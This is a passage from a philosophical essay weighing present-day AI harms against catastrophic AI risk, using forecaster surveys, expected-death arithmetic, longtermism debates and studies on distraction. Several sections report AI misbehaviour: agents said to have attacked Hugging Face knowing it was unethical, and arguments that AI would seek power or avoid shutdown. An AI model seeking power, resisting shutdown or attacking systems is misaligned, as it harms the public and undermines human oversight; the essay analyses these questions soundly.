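If the pathway claim is true, people who worry about catastrophe have a reason to reduce present-day harms, but only in proportion to how much each harm adds to the risk. Ranking harms this way may produce a very different order from ranking them by the suffering they cause today.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen roughly rank AI's effects by counting how many sources of existential risk each one makes worse. Tension between states ranks near the top because it affects five of the six sources in their diagram. Surveillance affects only one, the rise of a permanently repressive regime. They call these conclusions highly uncertain, and counting is a crude method, since one strong effect may outweigh five weak ones. The size of each danger also matters. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century. If tension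 between states raised that chance from 10% to 11%, the increase would be ten times what misinformation added in the pandemic example.

Yet rivalry over AI is hardly a present-day harm, because few people have suffered from it so far. Biased medical software affects a great many patients now, but discrimination is not among the seven kinds of link in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram. Kasirzadeh also accepts that not every social risk of AI has existential implications. Someone who cares only about catastrophe would probably give biased medical software a low priority, though anyone who cares about the patients for their own sake can ignore that ranking.

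Reducing a present harm may not be the best way to prevent a catastrophe, even if the harm adds a good deal to the risk. In the pandemic example, removing all the misinformation would lower the chance that a deadly outbreak ends in catastrophe from 6% to 5%. If better vaccines and stocks of protective equipment could lower it to 4% for the same money, a person worried only about the catastrophe should pay for those first.

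## Whether caring about one commits a person to caring about the other

According to the commitment claim, anyone who cares about the people AI hurts today must also care about the people it may kill later, and vice versa, even if neither harm affects the other.

Whether caring about present-day AI harms commits a person to caring about future AI catastrophe, or the reverse, depends on what caring means. People use the word in at least four ways. A nurse in Leeds can consistently judge that malaria is important, feel little about it because she has never met a patient with it, rank it below the problems of her own ward, and never work on it.

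AI researchers have similarly mixed attitudes. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, summarises a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024. Just over half of the researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. But when asked about the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and only 43% about AI causing a catastrophe. The thirty-year limit may explain part of this difference, since the question about extinction had no end date, but people can evidently think a disaster fairly probable and still worry more about something else. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

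### From present harms to future ones

Written out, the argument that leads from present-day harms to catastrophic risk has four premises.

1. AI's present-day harms matter because they hurt people.
2. A harm does not matter less merely because it happens later.
3. AI could later hurt far more people, far more severely, and the probability is too high to ignore.
4. People can do something now to reduce that probability.

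Anyone who accepts all four has the same kind of reason to care about catastrophic risk as about present-day harms.

The premise about dates is hard to reject. A company whose pill kills people after ten years is no better than one whose pill kills them in a week. Economists give less weight to later benefits, but often because people may be richer by then or because the benefit may never arrive. These reasons concern wealth and uncertainty rather than the date itself, and the argument's reference to probability already covers uncertainty.

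The four premises don't require *strong longtermism*, the view that the best actions today are, in the most important decisions, those with the best effects on the far future, although critics often assume that concern about extinction depends on it. Extinction in 2050 would kill many people who are alive today, including children who start school this year, who will not yet be thirty. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If extinction happened that soon, most of the victims would be people who are alive now.

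If the catastrophe came in 2095 instead, most of its victims would be people not yet born, and the argument would also need the belief that they matter. That is still a modest belief. Müller and Spielkamp reject strong longtermism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but they accept that future individuals matter and that people should take steps to leave them a decent world.

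### What a small probability amounts to

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Expected deaths are an average over possible futures. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, everybody dies in one future out of 1,000 and nobody dies in the rest. A measure that removes a hundredth of that risk, lowering it to 0.099%, prevents 80,000 expected deaths. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, removing a hundredth of the risk prevents less than a tenth of one expected death.

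| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented by removing a hundredth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 8 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 0.08 |

Whether concern about present-day AI harms commits a person to concern about future AI catastrophe, or the reverse, depends on her beliefs about AI as well as her values. Two people can therefore agree completely about the value of human life and disagree about whether AI catastrophe deserves any effort.

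Ranking one danger above another takes more information. Suppose the money for this measure could instead save L people for certain. If N is the number of people at risk and r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, the measure saves more lives in expectation only when the probability of extinction is above

L ÷ (N × r)

If L is 1,000 and r is a hundredth, this threshold is 1 in 80,000, and a person who puts the risk at 0.1% should pay for the measure. But if the measure removes only a millionth of the risk, the threshold rises to 12.5%, which is higher than most forecasts. People argue much more about the probability of extinction than about r, although r matters just as much and nobody has a good way to measure it.

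### How low the probability can go

Price (2024) uses his title, *Big bang, low bar*, as a slogan for the rule he and Connelly had applied to *Nature*'s editorial, that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. He takes a rough figure from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year. He suggests the resulting rate, about one accident per 10 million flights, as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species.

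The comparison with airline safety is crude in more than one way. Airlines take the risk with every flight, whereas humanity would run the risk of extinction by AI perhaps once. And if the acceptable probability falls as the number of deaths rises, one in 10 million is far too high. A crash might kill 160 people, and extinction would kill 50 million times as many. In proportion, the limit would be one in 500 trillion, and nobody could show that any important new technology was that safe.

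Price calls this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a philosopher out of his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the money. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can win an argument by describing a larger disaster. Price grants that the worry is reasonable but says it doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

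So the low bar shows only that "probably not" is a bad reason for ignoring an extinction risk, which is less than the slogan suggests. To avoid Pascal's mugging, Price has to rely on experts who put the risk well above one in 10 million, and what those experts believe is a matter of evidence.

### What forecasters believe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports the forecasters' estimates when they assumed nothing about how fast AI would improve.

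Others have asked about different outcomes. AI Impacts asks researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and Kauk (2026) analysed the 2023 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise in which 22 people who disagreed about existential catastrophe tried to find out why. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarises an earlier comparison of experts and superforecasters.

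| Who | What AI would cause | By | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) | Kauk |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) | Portfolio |
| Experts, 2026 | Death of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% (median) | Insider.gr |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Death of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.4% (median) | Insider.gr |
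| AI experts, earlier study | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Digital Watch |
| Superforecasters, earlier study | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Digital Watch |
| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The two groups' estimates in the adversarial collaboration differ by a factor of more than 150, but even the sceptics' estimate is slightly above the 0.1% in the worked example. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 0.1% to a catastrophe by 2030. If that catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, this amounts to at least 800,000 expected deaths.

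Individuals disagree widely, which the medians don't show. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some prominent people are more worried than any of the groups. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he considers the death of everyone the most likely outcome. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

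The surveys have weaknesses of their own. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, and people who work at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when the question asked for a one-in-so-many chance and offered comparisons such as lightning strikes. Those who answered "5%" may have meant little more than "unlikely but possible".

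Kauk also asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. This is hardly independent support for the figure, because the models learned from human writing, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

What should someone do who finds the sceptics convincing but knows that the others are not fools? She might give each group some weight. If she is 99% sure that the sceptical group's 0.12% is right and gives the concerned group's 20% the remaining 1%, her overall estimate is

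0.99 × 0.12% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.32%

That is nearly three times the sceptics' own figure. To reach one in a billion, she would need to be almost certain that the concerned group had no basis for its estimate. This is the best argument for the premise about probability, but a critic will suspect a Pascal's mugging, because the people who give the highest estimates have the most influence on the average. Giving them that influence is reasonable only if they have earned some trust by knowing the subject.

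### Doubts about the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor of Normal Tech argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but extinction caused by AI has no precedent, and there is no tested theory for calculating its probability. Skill at forecasting other events is of limited help. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, it almost certainly won't happen, and a forecaster who said 1% will look almost as accurate as one who gave the correct figure.

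Müller and Spielkamp make a similar objection, accusing longtermists of false precision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable to differ from religious arguments.

Price replies with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had damaged the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers aimed to have no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the investigation, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a long record of launches to work from. The engineers who designed the seals argued for hours against launching in the cold, but the managers overruled them. Price concludes that decision-makers often have only rough expert judgements to rely on, and that doing nothing is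 also a choice.

However, the *Challenger* engineers knew the shuttle's seals well, while nobody has built a superintelligence to study. Price acknowledges that expertise was unusually clear in the *Challenger* case. His point about doing nothing is stronger. A government that refuses to use unreliable forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on AI safety. If it spends nothing because the probability of catastrophe is unknown, it is treating that probability as close to zero.

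Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about how to rank the two concerns. If the true probability could be anywhere from one in a million to 10%, the measure in the example prevents between 80 and 8 million expected deaths, a range too wide to base a budget on. People who distrust the forecasts can therefore consistently refuse to put catastrophe first, though they will find it harder to show that it deserves no attention.

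### Whether AI would seek that much power

One can also challenge the probability by examining the reasons behind it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives a more detailed version of this doubt.

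Bengio, among others, argues that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may find power useful and still be unwilling to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems will want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

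One common argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is that people will give it the wrong goals. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that sets out to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every human being tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do such a thing, and it answered that it would not, on moral grounds. He thinks systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to take a badly worded goal so literally. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was unethical and carried it out anyway.

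Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. In a simple example of their reasoning, an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it values these outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down has the highest value in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent would stay on in the other four. The more an agent can do while it is on, the smaller the share of orders in which it would shut down.

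Thorstad objects that an agent doesn't get its values at random. Thorstad himself could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most of these options are crimes, but their number doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he learned his values in a way that rules crimes out. He also points out that if the counting argument worked, there would be an easy solution. Designers could replace the single off state with seven harmless activities, such as counting different kinds of sheep, and one of these would then be the agent's favourite in seven cases out of nine.

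These are good objections to the claim that a wide range of AI systems would seek catastrophic power, but they are less reassuring about the possibility that one very capable system might. Not all the feared catastrophes depend on AI seeking power, either. Insider.gr reports that the institute's forecasters also mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation, and one thought the most plausible routes to deaths on that scale would involve human decisions.

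Thorstad weakens an argument for a high probability of extinction but doesn't offer his own estimate. If he persuades a reader to lower hers from 10% to 1%, the expected death toll is still 80 million. He has a stronger case when he says that doubts about these threats may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. A tenfold drop in probability could easily change which problem comes first, even if extinction still mattered.

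### Injustice and its victims

Some critics would reject the argument even if they accepted all of its numbers. In *Scientific American* in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote that the real threat from AI was harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity. In each of these harms, somebody wrongs another person, who often has little power to object.

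Jecker and colleagues explain why a critic like this might resist adding up expected deaths. They report the charge that effective altruism, with its emphasis on impartiality, wellbeing and doing the most good, conflicts with movements that take the standpoint of oppressed people seriously. They agree that the trillions of people who may live in the future matter, but write that "ethics is about more than doing the math". They would start by ensuring that people alive today can lead minimally good lives, and by questioning the power of large technology companies.

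The hospital algorithm shows how concern about injustice differs from concern about total harm. Suppose an improved version saved the lives of twenty more patients a year, all of them White, while Black patients still had to be sicker to get the same help. Someone who counts only deaths would welcome the change, but someone who objected to the original algorithm because it was unfair would have the same reason to object to the new one. So people can oppose discriminatory AI without accepting that their real aim is to minimise total harm, and the premise that present harms matter because they hurt people leaves out their concern about unfairness.

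The best reply is that a catastrophe would also be an injustice. International Business Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". If he is right, a few companies are exposing 8 billion people to a lethal risk without asking them. Most of those people would get little of the profit and have no way to stop the companies. This is more like what the Dutch tax office did to parents than like an earthquake. The wrong would also be happening now, just as a drunk driver wrongs the people on the pavement even if he hits no one.

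This reply should appeal especially to Jecker and colleagues, who already object to the companies' power. But the argument still depends on how probable the harm is. Exposing the public to a one-in-a-billion risk doesn't wrong anyone, since if it did, everyone who drives to work would be wronging the public. And a critic may accept that reckless companies commit an injustice and still think that a person whom the police have wrongly arrested has a stronger claim on her help than people who may never be harmed.

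A person who cared *only* about injustice could avoid the commitment if she believed that a catastrophe would be nobody's fault. But she would also have no reason to care about the victims of an earthquake. This position is consistent, though probably few people hold it.

### People with names

Most people respond more strongly to a person they can identify than to a number. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public would send money to save a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but few would mind if a lack of tax revenue let hospitals deteriorate and a few more patients died. On this view, people would respond more strongly to the identifiable parents in the Dutch scandal than to the statistical victims of a possible catastrophe.

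The preference has a moral argument behind it as well as a psychological one. Some philosophers think people should compare the complaints of individuals instead of adding them together. A measure that reduces the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.099% lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Anyone who missed such a small benefit would have only a weak complaint, while a mother who has lost her home over a false accusation of fraud has a very serious one. If complaints can't be added together, hers comes first no matter how many people would share the small benefit.

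But this principle would also rule out much ordinary public health work. A safer road junction or a vaccination campaign may improve each person's chance of survival only slightly, yet governments rightly pay for them because they know that some people will otherwise die.

The distinction between named and statistical victims also fits AI badly. Patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over may never find out. Nobody knows whom next year's fraud detector will accuse, so an audit that prevents a second scandal helps statistical people, as AI safety research does. An extinction, on the other hand, would kill everyone alive at the time, including the Dutch parents if it happened soon.

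One duty to identified people still holds despite these replies. The Dutch government owes money to the families it wronged, and it can't pay that debt by preventing a future disaster, however large. Such a debt gives the wrongdoer a reason to put present victims first, but it gives much less reason to a citizen of another country deciding which charity to support.

### Whether anyone can do anything yet

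The argument also fails if no available measure lowers the risk. Engineers in 1900 could have worried about nuclear war without being able to do anything useful about it. If dangerous AI would work quite differently from today's systems, research on today's systems may be wasted, which would be a reason to wait.

This was easier to believe when most researchers expected very capable AI to be far away. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 their date was 2042, according to Portfolio. The timing is less certain than it looks, because their date for the automation of every occupation, instead of every task, was 2098. Price also quotes a warning from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh that decisions about technology now may heavily constrain the choices available later. If so, people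 who wait until the danger is clear may lose their best options.

The experts the Forecasting Research Institute consulted put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. This suggests that slowing AI progress could help, but the forecasts don't estimate what any particular law would achieve. A world in which AI progresses slowly, perhaps because the technology is harder than expected, may differ in many ways from one in which governments force companies to wait.

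AI researchers disagree about the remedy. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years with faster development, 29% with the current pace and 34% with slower development. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more or much more work on AI safety. This is some evidence that there is useful safety work to do, although researchers usually favour more research.

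If nothing useful can be done yet to prevent an AI catastrophe, spending money on prevention would be pointless, but the danger could still be important. People can reasonably consider a disease terrible while admitting that nobody knows how to treat it, and the lack of a treatment gives them a reason to look out for one.

### From future harms to present ones

The commitment seems easier to establish in the other direction, from concern about future catastrophe to concern about present harms. People who fear extinction because it would kill people already care about people, and AI is harming people today. Those harms have already happened, so their probability is not in doubt. An advocate of AI safety who was moved by 8 million expected deaths but indifferent to tens of thousands of impoverished families would need to explain why only hypothetical suffering counts.

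She could explain it if she valued the survival of humanity, or of its art and science, and not the welfare of individual people. A false accusation of fraud would then leave nearly everything she cared about intact. This view is possible but hard to reconcile with the expected-deaths argument, which depends on counting individuals.

Strong longtermism presents a more important difficulty. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend the view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argue from the enormous number of people who may live in the future. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 100 trillion people will live later if humanity survives this century. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, the measure that removes a hundredth of it prevents only 0.08 deaths among people alive now. In expectation, though, it makes possible

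100,000,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 × 0.01 = 1,000

future lives. With numbers like these, what an action does for people in this century hardly affects the total. An early version of the paper drew the conclusion that, when evaluating an action, people could often begin by ignoring the first hundred or even thousand years of its effects, which would serve mainly to break ties.

Müller and Spielkamp think people with the two concerns can't cooperate as long as longtermists reason this way, "because one framework is designed to override the other". They say longtermists who use this method can't treat present harms as comparably important, since any chance of affecting vast numbers of future people outweighs them. They also say the method neglects rights. If people have a right to fair treatment, benefiting others doesn't make up for violating it, no matter how many others benefit.

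Defenders of strong longtermism reply that it applies to the most important decisions, such as how to spend a large charitable fund or what career to choose, and doesn't require a tax official to ignore the parent at her desk. They also reply that people aren't necessarily required to do whatever has the best results. Greaves and MacAskill do argue for a duty to do what is nearly best for the far future, but only when this breaks no serious moral rule and demands a comparatively minor sacrifice from the person acting. Their argument therefore couldn't justify accusing innocent families of fraud to raise money for AI safety.

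Longtermists can add that they leave near-term effects out of a calculation because those effects are relatively small, without thinking them worthless. They can believe that a person alive today matters exactly as much as a person in the year 3000, while observing that far more people may live in the future.

These answers rebut the charge that strong longtermists cannot consider present harms important, but they are less successful against the complaint about priorities. Müller and Spielkamp want present victims to have a fair share in decisions such as how foundations and governments spend money on AI, and strong longtermism applies to those same decisions. A rule against doing wrong doesn't oblige anyone to help people whom others have wronged. A foundation that followed the theory strictly could consider discrimination a serious evil and still spend nothing to stop it, unless doing so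 also improved the far future.

Most people who worry about AI catastrophe don't need strong longtermism to justify their concern. At the probabilities in the forecasters' table, the threat to people alive today is enough to make the risk important. Strong longtermism makes the greatest difference when the probability is one in a billion, because concern for people alive today would then give no reason to act.

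### What consistency requires

If caring about something means judging it important, caring about either present-day harms or future catastrophe mostly commits a person to caring about the other. A person who objects to present-day harms because they hurt people should also consider catastrophic risk important, unless she has good reason to think catastrophe thousands of times less likely than even sceptical forecasters do, or she cares about people only as victims of injustice. The commitment is stronger for a person who starts from concern about catastrophe, because present-day harms have already occurred and recognising them doesn't depend on a forecast.

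Being upset about one doesn't commit a person to being upset about the other. Few people can feel eighty thousand times as much for eighty thousand expected deaths as for one, and it would be unbearable if they could. A campaigner who is distressed by a man's wrongful arrest but feels nothing about what might happen in 2050 isn't making a mistake, provided she doesn't take her lack of feeling as evidence that nothing is at stake. The same is true of an engineer who worries about superintelligence but has never thought about benefit fraud.

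Consistency doesn't determine which concern comes first. The order depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much of the risk a given measure would remove, what else the money could fund, and whether the person owes anything to those already harmed. People can order the concerns differently without contradicting themselves, though any of them may be wrong. Müller and Spielkamp can put present victims first because they think rights matter more than the number of people affected, while a strong longtermist can put extinction first because she thinks the order should depend on that number.

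Working on one concern commits a person to even less. A lawyer who represents wrongly accused parents probably has no skill that would help control a superintelligence, and the parents need her. If she agrees that a catastrophe is possible and would be terrible, she can't consistently tell other people that preventing it doesn't matter. She can still complain that efforts to prevent it take money and attention from her clients, and whether she is right depends on what newspapers cover and how budgets are spent.

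## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

The lawyer who complains that warnings of extinction take attention from her clients is making a causal claim, which could hold for newspapers but not for voters, or have held in 2023 but not now. Critics still make this claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, concludes that the real danger is a regime of power that companies have already installed "under the cover" of technical progress and existential peril. People on both sides of the dispute usually offer little evidence.

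In a 2023 article for Noema, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers explained how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. A government passes only so many laws a year, and an academic can study only so many risks. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects. If famous scientists make extinction one of those subjects, others follow, and surveillance or biased decisions get less time than before. Richards and his colleagues expected problems outside AI, such as pandemics and migration crises, to lose attention as well.

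They wrote that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention from present-day harms, which is too strong. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 10 on catastrophe and 90 on present-day harms. Then catastrophe's share rises to 40%. If the paper still prints 100 articles, present-day harms drop from 90 to 60. But if the alarm makes the editors so interested in AI that they print 200, present-day harms rise to 120. If T is the total number of articles and s is catastrophe's share, before (0) and after (1), present-day harms gain coverage when

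T₁ ÷ T₀ > (1 − s₀) ÷ (1 − s₁)

Here the right-hand side is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, so present-day harms get more articles if the total grows by more than half. The extra articles have to replace others, perhaps on football or the climate, and Leah Stokes made roughly this complaint in September 2026. Richards and his colleagues partly accepted the point. They thought talk of rogue superintelligence might usefully draw the public and policymakers to AI safety, but worried that such an emotive subject could backfire.

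### The argument as critics usually make it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the distraction claim from opinion pieces and interviews. In this version, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The paper examines whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present-day harms.

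Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. AI executives were prominent in policy discussions, but executives in other industries have long been prominent in theirs, and tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company's contracts discouraged staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company trying to draw attention to those risks would be unlikely to do. Present-day harms also continued to receive attention. NBC News reported in February 2024 that Google's chief executive had called the company's biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Politicians continued to deal with deepfakes and other present-day harms.

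These examples are reasonable but few, and one episode at Google is weak evidence of what companies usually do. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. A bigger problem is that none of the four effects is the one Richards and his colleagues described. A newspaper could neglect biased hiring software because its readers prefer stories about superintelligence, even if no executive or politician wanted it to.

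The paper addresses finite attention only briefly, replying that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. It concedes that there may be some distraction and some real trade-offs. For instance, a person worried about present-day harms might want developers to remove bias and toxic language from training data, while a person worried about extinction might think this useless. The paper concludes that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which does not show that they are false.

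### Whether people run out of worry

A psychological theory called the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis would support the distraction claim. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat they become less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worry about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. They did this twice for the same farming decisions, the second time after receiving a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. With the forecast, they worried more about the weather and less about politics, although nothing political had changed.

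Weber therefore warned climate campaigners that frightening people could have side effects. She also described a *single action bias*, where people who have taken one step against a danger tend not to take a second, presumably because the first relieved their worry. For example, farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops. If this applies to politicians, passing one AI law could distract them more than reading about extinction would. But farmers with full grain stores may simply have needed insurance less.

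The rival theory is *affect generalisation*, in which worry about one threat spreads to related ones. A woman who reads that AI might escape human control could become more suspicious of the software that screens her job applications. Marasco (2023) looked for both patterns in opinion surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019, using equations that ecologists developed for species that compete with or help each other. Concern about the environment and concern about the economy often grew together, as affect generalisation predicts, but the pattern for other pairs of concerns was closer to competition.

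The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harsher test, because it presented almost everyone with a new threat at the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, compared the same 1,858 British people's answers from April 2019 and June 2020. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. It fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale on the fourth, which was about the respondent's own family. After three months of lockdown, 55% still thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose Covid. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

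Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The team concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Their earlier conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When Covid took up more of the discussion, climate change and terrorism took up less, but the economy and unemployment took up more. Covid seems to have drawn attention towards subjects connected with it and away from others.

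*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the findings mixed and cites some studies in which worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic or armed conflict. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, studied whether the experience of war changed Ukrainians' concern about the climate, and Re.Climate's *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis* describes their results as a challenge to the theory.

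The difference between worry and attention matters for AI because the distraction claim is mostly about attention. If people behave as they did during the pandemic, they could still think biased software is a serious problem while hearing and talking about it much less.

### An experiment with headlines

The best direct test of the distraction claim measures worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the University of Zurich experiments that found much more public concern about present AI risks than about future catastrophes. The three experiments ran in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

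One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present-day harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

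In Study 1, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them, a measure the researchers call *capability*. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance that the outcome would occur within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. Study 3 used all three measures.

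The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved the average rating. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four could pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
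|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present-day harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, present-day harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present-day harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present-day harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
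| Likelihood, present-day harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present-day harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present-day harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people think AI was more capable of causing present-day harms, an instance of affect generalisation. The second effect was weaker in Study 3 and could have been due to chance.

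One result supports the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk thought present-day harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, but that alone is a poor reason to dismiss the result. A better reason to doubt it is that in Study 3, where more people answered the same question, there was a small difference in the opposite direction.

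Judging from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The failure to replicate therefore makes a drop as large as 0.42 unlikely among Americans like those in Study 3, but a slight drop remains possible. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Participants in Study 2, half of whom were British, rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated all the statements. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which isn't clearly different from zero and would hardly matter if it were real.

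Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair. Their title goes a little further than that.

### From readers to editors

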